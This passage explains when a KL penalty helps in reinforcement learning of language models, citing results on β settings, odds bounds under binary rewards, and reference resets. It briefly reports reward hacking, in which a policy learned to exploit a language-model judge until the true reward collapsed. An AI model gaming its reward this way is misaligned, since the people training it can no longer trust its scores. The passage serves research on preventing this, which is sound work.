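One of the main reasons for a KL penalty is that a reward model can become less accurate as the policy moves away from the data used to train that model. This reason is weaker when a check grades each answer directly, because the check's accuracy doesn't depend on that data. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based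 rewards. The penalty slows training and may not improve the result.

Several tests on reasoning models support this choice. *AGPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three settings of β:

| β | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 96.6 | 30.1 | 76.8 |
| 0.0005 | 76.8 | 96.0 | 29.2 | 76.4 |
| 0.001 | 76.3 | 96.3 | 28.5 | 76.6 |

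Training without a penalty gave slightly better results throughout, but performance declined noticeably when it continued for hundreds of steps. *iGRPO* (2026) also found only small differences. The best average score, 70.23%, came with β = 0.0001, but the team chose β = 0 because it made training simpler.

These tests compare no penalty with a very weak one. At β = 0.001, ten nats of drift lower the reward by only 0.01, so the penalty hardly discourages any change that produces a right answer. The tests show that a weak penalty adds little in these runs, but they are much weaker evidence about what a strong one would protect.

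The effect of removing the penalty also depends on the reward. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing it raised accuracy under plain GRPO, where the reward checked correctness directly, but lowered accuracy when the reward also included a score not directly tied to correctness. Ackermann and colleagues found a more serious failure when they trained a small model on grade-school mathematics with a larger language model as the judge. The true reward eventually collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the judge, even though the judge was given the correct answer.

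### When closeness helps and when it blocks learning

Staying close to the initial policy is most useful when the reward is a learned estimate, or when the model has to keep abilities that the reward doesn't test. It hinders learning when the reward is reliable but the model rarely succeeds. With a 0-or-1 reward and a penalty of weight β, RL can multiply the odds of success by at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.25 this factor is about 55, which can raise a success rate of 0.3 to 0.96. But a rate of 0.01 can rise only to 0.36, and a rate of 0.001 only to 0.05. The same penalty therefore has little effect on tasks the model already does fairly well, but prevents most of the possible improvement on tasks it does badly.

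Developers can get around this limit by resetting the penalty's reference to the latest policy. In the same example, RL after one reset could raise the success rate from 0.36 to 0.97. A reset gives up some protection, because the penalty no longer measures how far the model has moved from its original starting point, but it doesn't necessarily make a learned reward less reliable. When Ackermann and colleagues used resets in training on human preferences, the policy settled in regions where small changes to its parameters affected the reward less and the reward model was more accurate. Penalising the size of the reward gradient directly has a similar effect, and it worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments with learned reward models, rule-based checks and language-model judges.
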